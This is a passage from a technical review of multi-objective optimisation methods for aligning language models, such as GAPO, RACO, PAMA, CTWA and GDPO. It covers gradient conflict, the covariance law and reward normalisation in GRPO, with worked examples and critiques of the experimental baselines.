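The case against using specialised optimisers in RLHF is much weaker. Xin and colleagues studied only supervised learning with fixed training examples, whereas in RLHF the policy generates the responses it learns from. Kurin and colleagues did test reinforcement learning, but on separate robot tasks, each with its own goal. Neither group tested objectives that score the same response, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, where a larger network can't remove the trade-off.

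## Conflict between alignment objectives in language models

Since 2025, several groups have adapted multi-task optimisers to objectives that score the same response, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They had to change the optimisers because alignment losses differ in scale, developers usually want a particular trade-off, and the gradients of a language model take up a lot of memory.

### Gradients of different sizes

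MGDA improves every objective at the same rate and stops when any one gradient reaches zero. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, argue that this suits alignment badly, because an objective that is already near its best value holds back the others. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by a power of its length before applying MGDA:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p}, \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2.$$

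A small step then improves each objective at a rate proportional to $\|g_i\|^p$, if MGDA gives that objective a positive weight. For the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1) from the earlier example, GAPO improves objective 1 about 2.8 times as fast as objective 2 when $p = 1$, and 8 times as fast when $p = 2$. With two objectives and $p = 1$, the update points in the same direction as Nash-MTL's, because both methods scale the gradients to length 1 before adding them.

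Li and colleagues treat a large gradient as a sign that an objective can still improve a lot, but the gradient may be large only because of the reward's units. Setting $p = 1$ removes MGDA's dependence on units, while $p = 2$ reverses it, so multiplying a reward by ten makes that objective improve more relative to the other.

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, object that scaling every gradient to length 1 makes a nearly solved objective as urgent as one that has hardly improved. Their method, designed for DPO, divides each gradient by its loss when it calculates the weights, but applies those weights to the original gradients:

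$$c = \arg\min_{c_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i c_i = 1} \Big\| \sum_i c_i \frac{g_i}{L_i} \Big\|, \qquad d = \sum_i c_i g_i.$$

If the lowest possible loss is zero, $L_i / \|g_i\|$ roughly estimates the distance to the optimum for objective $i$. Objectives that seem further from their optimum get more weight. On a two-parameter problem with a shared optimum, MGDA-Decoupled took 265 steps, against 319 for MGDA with gradients scaled to length 1 and 1,201 for equal weights, while ordinary MGDA stalled. However, every method used the same learning rate, and Elich and colleagues' results on a similar problem suggest that a different rate could change the comparison.

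MGDA's guarantee no longer holds when the weights are applied to the original gradients. The compatible losses from the earlier example have $L_1 = 8$ and $L_2 = 0.5$ at (4, 5). Dividing the gradients by these losses gives (0.5, 0) and (−2, 2), so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and the update is (3.39, 0.12). This update worsens objective 2 at a rate of 3.27, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe MGDA variants as improving all objectives at once. It may still be a good update, because both losses can reach zero and MGDA stalls on this problem because its updates never increase $L_2$. In DPO every loss starts at $\log 2$, so the first update is the same as MGDA's.

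### Keeping to the developer's weights

Li and colleagues also propose P-GAPO, which takes a preference vector $\lambda$ and uses the update $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i / \|g_i\|$. The preference vector gives only limited control over the result. When two gradients point in opposite directions, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 leave a net push of 0.6 towards objective 1. With exact gradients and small steps, P-GAPO would therefore continue past every compromise until objective 1 stopped improving. The same happens with more objectives if one has over half the weight. Real runs use noisy gradients and end after a fixed number of steps, so they can still produce intermediate models, but the theory doesn't determine which ones.

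RACO offers firmer control. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give each objective its own DPO loss and apply CAGrad to them, replacing the average gradient with the developer's weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. In their trials, CAGrad tended to give a large correction weight to the objective that the developer cared less about. RACO therefore clips each correction weight $p_i$ at the developer's weight:

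$$\tilde{p}_i = \min(p_i, w_i), \qquad d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\, \frac{\sum_i \tilde{p}_i g_i}{\big\|\sum_i \tilde{p}_i g_i\big\|}.$$

Suppose the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and CAGrad chooses correction weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Clipping changes these to 0.3 and 0.2, so objective 2's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. The formula rescales the correction to a fixed length, so only the ratio of the weights matters. With two objectives, clipping therefore has no effect when CAGrad puts all the correction weight on one of them. If all the weight is on objective 2, for example, clipping reduces it from 1 to 0.2, but the update stays the same.

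Chen, Li and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is a stationary point of the weighted loss. Gradient descent on the same loss has the same guarantee and a better bound on the number of steps, since RACO's bound grows with $c$, as CAGrad's does. If RACO gives better models than gradient descent, this theorem doesn't explain why. RACO might, for example, reach a better stationary point, or a better model before training ends.

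Their data on Reddit summaries show how severe the conflict can be. The two objectives are quality, as judged by people, and conciseness, which always favours the shorter summary. They rank the summaries in opposite order in 60% of the 92,858 pairs. Let $z$ be DPO's implied reward gap in favour of the higher-quality summary in such a pair. The losses are $-\log \sigma(z)$ for quality and $-\log \sigma(-z)$ for conciseness. Their gradients point in opposite directions, so no update can reduce both losses on that pair.

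A weighted sum handles this case well. With weight $w$ on quality, setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero gives

$$-w\,\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big) + (1 - w)\,\sigma(z) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad \sigma(z) = w.$$

A weight of 0.8 produces an implied 80% preference for the better summary, and changing the weight can produce any other trade-off. Chen, Li and colleagues give a small example containing only such pairs, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The lowest possible weighted loss is 0.199. Gradient descent on the weighted sum came closest, reaching 0.20 after 100 steps, compared with 0.22 for RACO, which adds clipping to CAGrad, and 0.27 for CAGrad without clipping.

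### The memory cost of separate gradients

For a model with 7 billion parameters, storing separate 16-bit gradients for five objectives takes 70 GB, compared with 14 GB for the single gradient of their weighted sum.

GAPO avoids this by calculating its weights from the gradients of the last layer only. If that layer holds a thirty-second of the parameters, five gradients take up 2.2 GB. But the guarantee of improving every objective then covers only changes to the last layer, and two objectives could agree there while conflicting in the rest of the network.

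Small adapters also solve the storage problem. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains two thin matrices alongside each chosen weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, while its rank-16 adapter has $16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 131{,}072$. Adapters on four such matrices in each of 32 layers have 16.8 million parameters in total, so five gradients take up 168 MB instead of 70 GB. Each objective still needs its own backward pass through the model. With so few trainable parameters, the objectives may compete more for capacity. The RACO and MGDA-Decoupled experiments trained all the parameters.

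He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid the search over separate gradients. Their method, PAMA, adapts MGDA's problem to RLHF and replaces the search with a closed-form solution. The structure of policy gradients makes such shortcuts possible. If $A_i$ is the advantage of a response on objective $i$, the gradient for that objective is $g_i = \mathbb{E}[A_i \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$. Different objectives multiply the same vector by different numbers, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

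$$\Big\| \sum_i c_i g_i \Big\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i c_i A_i\Big)^2\Big]\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\|^2\big].$$

Only the first factor depends on the weights, and calculating it takes one number per response and objective. However, minimising an upper bound can give different weights from minimising the length, so this kind of shortcut may not match MGDA.

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point. As explained earlier, such a point need not be balanced or Pareto optimal, although they describe it as a balanced trade-off where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

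*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a weighted sum of rewards but uses gradients to adjust the weights during training. Unlike PAMA, the method still needs a gradient for each objective.

### How strong the baselines were

The experiments vary in how much tuning, if any, the weighted-sum baseline received.

| Method | Models | Data and objectives | Weighted-sum baseline |
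|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO | Mistral-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | None listed in the main results |
| MGDA-Decoupled | Gemma-2-2b-it, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | UltraFeedback: instruction following, honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness | Equal weights only |
| RACO | Qwen3-4B, Llama3.1-8B, Gemma3-4B | Reddit summaries: quality against conciseness or faithfulness; BeaverTails: helpfulness, harmlessness | Same weights as RACO, default DPO settings |
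| Dynamic reward weighting | Qwen3-8B | MATH500: objectives include accuracy and conciseness | Several fixed weightings |

The GAPO experiments show a clear conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, training for helpfulness alone gave scores of 9.52 on helpfulness and −11.77 on harmlessness, while training for safety alone gave −7.21 and 13.05. GAPO with $p = 1$ scored 7.48 and 7.92, an average of 7.70, compared with 6.64 for MGDA, the best baseline on this average. On HH-RLHF, GAPO's best average was 11.23 and the best baseline's was 10.45. But the most important baseline to include is an equally weighted sum of the two rewards, because training on it would directly target a high average if the same reward models are used for training and scoring.

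Vári-Kakas and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with the highest-rated responses in UltraFeedback. For Gemma, only MGDA-Decoupled produced a statistically significant overall gain, raising the net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 percentage points over the starting model. The significance test doesn't compare MGDA-Decoupled with equal weights, and MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights by only 0.3 to 0.7 points on the individual objectives. On the smaller Qwen model, MGDA with gradients scaled to length 1 did better than MGDA-Decoupled on three of the four objectives.

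RACO has the strongest evidence of the three, because Chen, Li and colleagues compared fronts across five weightings. On the summaries, a weighted sum with unequal weights generally improved the objective with the larger weight and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. RACO's front was also the outermost for quality and conciseness on both models. However, they tuned RACO's constant $c$ for different models, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8, and report no similar search over the baseline's learning rate.

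On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the weighted sum for four models, each at three weightings. RACO's win rate averaged 56.8% and ranged from 47.6% to 70.5%. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/166, allowing for rounding, so each is probably based on no more than 166 judgements. With 166 judgements, a win rate must be about 7.6 points above 50% to be distinguishable from chance, and six of the twelve win rates are.

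The judge also had instructions to prioritise harmlessness, even when comparing models trained with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. A method that shifts those models towards harmlessness would win more comparisons, but a developer could get a similar shift by lowering that weight. The fronts are therefore more informative than the win rates.

Lu, Wang and colleagues report that dynamic reward weighting beat all their fixed weightings, under both GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient algorithm. The weight on conciseness quickly settled near 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept rising. They suggest that the model learns to be concise quickly but needs longer to become accurate. This would be a reason to change the weights during training, though a fixed weighting close to the values the method found would be another useful baseline.

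### Objectives that fall without gradient conflict

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested whether existing methods could improve three objectives together. They trained three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-1.7B-Base) to solve problems from MATH500. They used simple rules to score each response 0 or 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared an equally weighted sum with dynamic reward weighting, GradNorm, MGDA, Tchebycheff scalarisation, PAMA and a Lagrangian method, which treats some objectives as constraints.

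Every method had trouble with at least some of the models. On the instruction-tuned model, the weighted sum and dynamic reward weighting quickly lost accuracy as the answers became shorter and clearer. PAMA kept its accuracy there but neglected brevity and clarity. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the same training procedure could improve all three objectives.

Lu and Jiang attribute these failures to how the rewards vary together across the policy's own responses. Gradient conflict doesn't obviously explain them, because the cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly non-negative on all three models and moved towards zero during training.

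### The covariance law

Suppose that training raises the probability of responses with a high combined reward $s$. For a single prompt, an idealised update is

$$\pi_\eta(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\, e^{\eta s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\, e^{\eta s(y')}}.$$

This is the closed form for RLHF from the first section, with the current policy as the reference and $\beta = 1/\eta$. Differentiating at $\eta = 0$ shows that each response's probability changes at the rate $\pi(y)\,(s(y) - \mathbb{E}[s])$. Multiplying by the reward for objective $i$ and adding up over responses gives

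$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[r_i]\,\Big|_{\eta = 0} = \mathbb{E}[r_i s] - \mathbb{E}[r_i]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, s).$$

A small update improves objective $i$ if its score has a positive covariance with the combined reward, meaning that responses with a higher combined reward also tend to score higher on that objective. If the covariance is negative, the objective gets worse. With many prompts, the effect depends on the average of the covariances within each prompt. Lu and Jiang call this relationship the local covariance law.

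For a weighted sum $s = \sum_j w_j r_j$, the covariance is $\sum_j w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)$. Suppose two rewards have equal weights, standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, and a correlation of −0.5. Their covariance is $-0.5 \times 1 \times 0.2 = -0.1$, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, s) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.1) = 0.45, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r_2, s) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.04 - 0.1) = -0.03.$$

The first objective improves and the second gets worse. Rescaling both rewards to a standard deviation of 1 makes each covariance $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.25$, and both objectives improve.

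Hard objectives are especially vulnerable because a reward the model rarely earns varies little. A reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.2 if the model earns it 4% of the time and 0.5 if the model earns it half the time.

Changing the weights can work as well as rescaling. In the example, any weight on objective 1 between 0.09 and 0.29 improves both objectives. One way to find such a weight is to minimise the variance of the combined reward, which is MGDA's problem with covariances in place of the inner products between gradients. This gives a weight of 0.11, at which each objective's covariance with the combined reward is 0.024.

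With three or more objectives, rescaling the rewards may not prevent one of them from falling. Suppose three rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, and the third has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the others. With equal weights, the third reward's covariance with the combined reward is $(1 - 0.6 - 0.6)/3 \approx -0.07$, so optimising the combined reward can lower the third.

Something similar may have happened in Lu and Jiang's experiments. With equal weights, a wrong answer that is short and clear has a combined reward of 2/3, while a correct answer that is long and unclear has 1/3. A correct, short and clear answer would have the highest reward, but training can't reinforce it if the policy never produces it. Suppose the policy produces only the other two answers, and the wrong one starts with a probability of 10%. Each idealised update with $\eta = 0.3$ adds 0.1 to the log-odds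 of the wrong answer. Its probability reaches 50% after 22 updates and 90% after 44.

This could also explain why the models behaved differently, since some may produce the best kind of answer more often. Lu and Jiang's convergence analysis includes the probability of the best response as one factor, but they don't report measuring it for the three models.

### Why the two tests can disagree

If no two gradients conflict, a small enough step along their weighted sum can't make any objective worse, because objective $i$ improves at the rate $\sum_j w_j \langle g_i, g_j \rangle$ and every term is non-negative. This seems to contradict the drop in accuracy in some of the experiments.

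Part of the answer may be that the cosines were only mostly non-negative, and a cosine doesn't measure the sizes of the gradients. With two equally weighted objectives, if $g_1$ is 50 times as long as $g_2$, a cosine of −0.03 is enough to make objective 2 worse.

The two tests also assume different kinds of update. Suppose the policy produces three responses to a prompt:

| Response | Probability | Accuracy | Conciseness |
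|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and long | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The covariance of the two rewards is $0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = -0.04$. If each response has its own logit, the gradients of average accuracy and average conciseness are (0.12, 0.04, −0.16) and (0.12, −0.16, 0.04). Their cosine is about +0.04, so the gradients don't conflict by the usual definition. With a weight of 0.9 on conciseness, a small gradient step on the logits makes the policy more accurate, but the idealised update in the covariance law makes it less accurate.

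The difference arises because the inner product of the gradients weights each response by its squared probability, while the covariance weights it by its probability. The gradient test therefore gives less weight to the two less common responses, where the objectives disagree.

Real training differs from both idealisations because it updates parameters that many responses share, and optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradients. GRPO also clips updates that change token probabilities too much. Lu and Jiang show that a version of the law still holds with clipping if the clipped part of the update is small enough, and their experiments with GRPO gave similar results to those with REINFORCE.

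### Adjusting weights by covariance

Lu and Jiang turn the law into a method called Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA). It keeps a running average $\bar{c}_i$ of the covariance between each reward and the weight that training gives to each response. If this average falls below a target $c_i^*$, CTWA raises the objective's weight:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i \exp\!\big(\eta_\lambda \max(0,\ c_i^* - \bar{c}_i)\big).$$

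Weights never fall, but an objective loses influence when the others' weights grow. With Lu and Jiang's setting of $\eta_\lambda = 0.05$, a shortfall of 0.1 that lasted 500 steps would multiply a weight by about 12. CTWA needs no separate gradients because it uses the rewards and advantages that training already produces.

CTWA balanced the three objectives best in Lu and Jiang's experiments. On the two Qwen2.5 models, the Lagrangian method ended with slightly higher accuracy but did worse on conciseness and clarity.

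Lu and Jiang describe the three objectives as equally important, but they set CTWA's covariance target at 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the others. The weight on accuracy grew much faster than the other two, as those targets would suggest. The weighted sum kept equal weights throughout, and Lu and Jiang report no search over other values. A larger fixed weight on accuracy might have prevented much of the decline. Changing the weights during training could still help, because the covariances depend on the current policy and can change sign as it learns.

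## Objectives on different scales

Two objectives with equal weights can have unequal influence on training. Suppose a network labels the pixels of an image and estimates their depth, with squared error as the depth loss. Measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres multiplies this loss and its gradient by 10,000. The depth loss then dominates the update, even though the weights are still equal.

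In a weighted sum, objective $i$ contributes $w_i g_i$ to the update, so its influence depends on both its weight and the length of its gradient. The gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1) from the earlier example have lengths of 4 and 1.41, so at equal weights objective 1 has nearly three times the influence of objective 2. A developer can correct by hand for differences in scale that come from known units. Differences that have no obvious cause, or that change during training, are harder to correct, and several methods try to correct them automatically.

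### Uncertainty weighting and GradNorm

Uncertainty weighting treats a large loss as a sign of noise. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2018) introduced it in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*. For tasks that predict a number, they assume that the label equals the model's prediction plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Making the observed labels as probable as possible then means minimising

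$$\sum_i \left( \frac{L_i}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i \right),$$

where $L_i$ is the mean squared error on task $i$. Training adjusts each $\sigma_i$ along with the network. A larger $\sigma_i$ lowers the task's weight, and the logarithm stops it from growing forever.

Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_i$ to zero gives $\sigma_i^2 = L_i$, so the weight on task $i$ is $1/(2L_i)$. Losses of 10 and 0.1 get weights of 0.05 and 5. Substituting $\sigma_i^2 = L_i$ back into the objective gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log L_i$ plus a constant. Multiplying a loss by ten doesn't change the gradient of its logarithm, so the units no longer matter.

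Uncertainty weighting treats a large loss as a sign of noise, but a loss can also be large because the model hasn't learned the task yet. The method then gives less weight to the task that needs the most work. The formula also doesn't suit rewards, which come with no noise model and can be negative. If $L_i$ is negative, the sum has no minimum, because shrinking $\sigma_i$ keeps lowering it.

GradNorm, which Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues also published in 2018, works with gradients instead of losses. Let $G_i$ be the length of task $i$'s weighted gradient at the last shared layer, and $\bar{G}$ the average of these lengths. Let $\rho_i$ be the fraction of task $i$'s initial loss that remains, divided by the average of this fraction over all tasks. GradNorm adjusts the weights to reduce

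$$\sum_i \big|\, G_i - \bar{G}\, \rho_i^{\alpha} \,\big|,$$

treating the targets $\bar{G} \rho_i^{\alpha}$ as constants, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to the number of tasks. With $\alpha = 0$, the aim is simply to make the weighted gradients equally long. A larger $\alpha$ gives more influence to tasks whose losses have fallen less.

For gradients of length 4 and 1.41, $\alpha = 0$ gives weights of 0.52 and 1.48. Now suppose the first loss has fallen to 20% of its initial value and the second to 60%, so that $\rho_1 = 0.5$ and $\rho_2 = 1.5$. With $\alpha = 1$, the second weighted gradient should be three times as long as the first, which requires weights of 0.21 and 1.79.

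GradNorm relies on the assumptions that a gradient's length reflects only the scale of the loss, and that a loss that has fallen little can still fall much further. The second assumption fails when some losses can't fall as far as others. If noisy labels prevent a loss from dropping below 90% of its initial value, GradNorm keeps giving that task a larger share of the update. Uncertainty weighting would tend to give the task a smaller weight, since its loss stays large.

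### Gradient sizes in joint reinforcement learning

*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, measured how much gradient sizes differ between tasks when a language model learns several through reinforcement learning. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. One training mixture covered four domains: competitive programming, the MATH benchmark, questions about financial tables (FinQA), and Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The other contained three mathematics datasets of different difficulty. Each batch drew on all the tasks with equal probability, so dataset size could not cause an imbalance.

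Measuring the length of a gradient takes some care. If the batch gradient $\hat{g}$ estimates the true gradient $g$ from $B$ samples with covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g}\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{B}.$$

Noise inflates the measured size of a task's gradient, so a noisy task can appear to have a large gradient even if its true gradient is small. Wu and colleagues removed this bias by splitting each batch in half, estimating the gradient on each half, and taking the inner product of the two estimates. To save computation, they did this only for the last attention block.

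For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times as large as for MATH. Among the mathematics datasets, basic arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as the others. Its unsquared gradients were therefore up to about 5.7 times as large, in effect raising its learning rate by the same factor. Lowering the overall rate to keep arithmetic stable also slows training on everything else.

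A larger gradient might be justified if the task had more to gain. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared the average training reward just before and just after several points in training. Programming had the largest gradient but one of the smallest gains of the four domains. Arithmetic improved the least of the three mathematics datasets in the second half of training.

They also tried sampling tasks according to gradient size, while giving every task at least a 10% chance of selection. If gradient size indicated potential gains, this should have raised average accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average fell from 61.97 to 60.48 on the four domains and from 69.67 to 66.00 on mathematics. Three of the four averages for the smaller models also fell, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. The fourth, for the smaller Qwen model on mathematics, rose from 63.33 to 64.20.

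Most of these differences are too small to mean much. When Wu and colleagues repeated the four-domain test with a setting that made the sampling almost equal, the Llama model scored only 43.69, compared with 46.62 for exactly equal sampling. If two nearly identical procedures can differ by 2.9 points, a drop of 1.5 points is weak evidence of harm. Still, the results give no reason to favour tasks with large gradients.

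Curvature may explain this. For a quadratic loss $f = \tfrac{1}{2} a x^2$, the squared gradient is $a^2 x^2 = 2af$, so within one task it is proportional to the remaining loss. Between tasks, it also depends on the curvature $a$, so two tasks with equal room for improvement can have squared gradients that differ by a factor of 33. Wu and colleagues make a more general version of this argument for losses with bounded curvature.

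They found that the size of the advantages similarly tracked gradient size within a task but not between tasks. Prompt length didn't explain the imbalance either. FinQA had large gradients and the longest prompts, at about 1,160 tokens on average, but arithmetic had the largest gradients among the mathematics datasets and the shortest prompts, at about 105.

Wu and colleagues call for methods that correct the gradients directly, but they didn't test one, so their results don't show that making all gradients equally long would help. If a gradient's length is only weakly related to how much its task can gain, making the lengths equal may also be a poor choice.

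### How GRPO combines several rewards

When several rewards apply to one response, their scales matter through the advantage. Since GRPO takes only one reward, developers usually add the rewards and normalise the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show what this does to each reward. In a large group of responses, the correlation between reward $R_i$ and the advantage $A$ is

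$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_{\text{total}})}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_{\text{total}}}.$$

The numerator is the covariance that, by the covariance law, determines whether a small update improves the objective. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the expression simplifies to $\sigma_i / \sigma_{\text{total}}$. For example, two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the first has little effect on the GRPO update.

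Ichihara and colleagues found this problem in English-to-Japanese translation. They rewarded accuracy, measured by BLEURT, and readability, measured by jReadability, a metric for Japanese text. The readability score varied more. GRPO raised the Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and in some cases it wrote in English.

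Normalising the total also discards information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate this with a group of two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1). The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are about (−0.71, 0.71). If the second response earns both rewards, the totals are (0, 2) and the standard deviation doubles along with the gap, so the advantages are again about (−0.71, 0.71). Totals of (1, 2) give the same result. (The standard deviation here divides by the number of responses minus one. The version used earlier divides by the number of responses and would give −1 and 1 in each case, but the collapse is the same.)

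When GRPO samples two responses per prompt, their advantages depend only on which response has the higher total reward. The advantages are equally large for every prompt where the totals differ, whether the better response scored higher on one reward or on both.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, changes the order of the steps. It normalises each reward within the group before adding. If $r_{k,j}$ is reward $k$ for response $j$ in a group of $G$, then

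$$A_{k,j} = \frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}, \qquad A_j = \sum_k w_k A_{k,j}.$$

Finally, GDPO normalises the $A_j$ across the whole batch so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. MO-GRPO used the same formula a few months earlier, with equal weights and without this batch normalisation.

In the two-response example, each reward on which the responses differ now adds 0.71 to the advantage of the higher-scoring response and −0.71 to that of the other. A response that wins on both rewards gets an advantage of 1.41, while one that wins on one and ties on the other gets 0.71. The scale of a reward no longer affects the advantage, because multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten. Ichihara and colleagues show that if the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$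 with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards.

A simpler change is to subtract the mean and leave out the division. Totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) then give advantages of (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1). Liu and colleagues object that with more responses or more rewards, this produces far fewer distinct sets of advantages than GDPO. But the number of distinct sets is a poor measure of quality, since adding random noise to the advantages would also increase it.

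Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO recovers a signal from some groups in which all the totals are equal. Their example has three responses, with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's own equations give

$$(0.58,\ 0.58,\ -1.15) + (-0.58,\ -0.58,\ 1.15) = (0, 0, 0).$$

When the rewards have equal weights, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly and normalising across the batch does not restore them, so the claim is wrong in that case. The same happens with any two rewards whose sum is constant within the group, because they have equal standard deviations and opposite deviations from their means.

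With three rewards, GDPO can assign different advantages to responses whose total rewards are equal. Suppose four responses score (1, 1, 0, 0) on the first criterion, (0, 0, 1, 0) on the second and (0, 0, 0, 1) on the third. Each response's total is 1, but GDPO's advantages before batch normalisation are about −0.13 for the first two responses and 0.13 for the other two, because it favours responses that earned a reward few others earned. Whether this is desirable is debatable, since the four responses are equally good under the developer's equal weights.

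GDPO's benefit is clearer when the weights are unequal. In the three-response example, suppose the weights are 1 and 0.9. GRPO's totals are (1, 1, 0.9), and normalising them gives (0.58, 0.58, −1.15), the same result as using the first reward alone. GDPO's values are a tenth as large before batch normalisation, which reflects the small difference between the weights.

### Results for tools, mathematics and translation

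Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model chooses a software function and fills in its arguments. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1, so correctness had six times the range. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8% and followed the format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With 3 billion parameters, the gains shrank to 1.7 percentage points on accuracy and 0.6 on format. Models trained using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation never learned the format.

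In *SAW*, a second group (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) got a less consistent result from the same training data. On a newer version of the benchmark, GDPO scored higher than GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters (33.8% to 32.6%) but lower at 3 billion (35.6% to 36.3%).

In the mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained three models with GRPO and GDPO for 500 steps, using 16 responses per problem. With both methods, the length reward became nearly perfect within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered better with GDPO. On the smallest model, it began to fall again with GRPO after about 400 steps.

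The table shows the results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over the limit before training | Over the limit, GRPO | Over the limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
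| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

All three models were more accurate after training with GDPO than with GRPO, but their accuracy was still 0.4, 2.3 and 6.8 points lower than before training. This loss may be acceptable in exchange for much shorter answers, but not to a developer who cares mainly about accuracy. Training reduced accuracy less on easier problems. On the other four benchmarks, the models trained with GDPO were more accurate than the starting models in ten of twelve cases.

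Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all fifteen comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is therefore better supported for the length limit than for accuracy. In their coding experiment with three rewards, pass rates differed by at most 0.7 points, but GDPO's responses had fewer bugs and exceeded the length limit less often on all four benchmarks.

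In translation, normalising each reward separately kept the model from optimising readability alone. GPT-4o-mini judged MO-GRPO's Japanese translations better than the untrained Llama model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's. When the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

Two further tests suggest that most of this gain doesn't require MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language, which repaired the flaw in the readability reward. GRPO's win rate for Chinese then rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. They also measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and kept those values fixed during training, which also prevented the problem. Dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation is the same as choosing fixed weights,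 so a weighted sum with sensible weights did almost as well as MO-GRPO. However, the statistics differ between datasets, so the constants may not transfer.

Separate normalisation can also leave a model almost unchanged by training. On general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that scores long answers higher with a reward for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score. For Qwen, the reward model's score went from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44. They regard staying near the starting model as the best outcome when rewards conflict like this, but not training at all would have given nearly the same scores. Opposed rewards with equal influence tend to cancel, as in the three-response example.

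### Why a smaller weight can change very little

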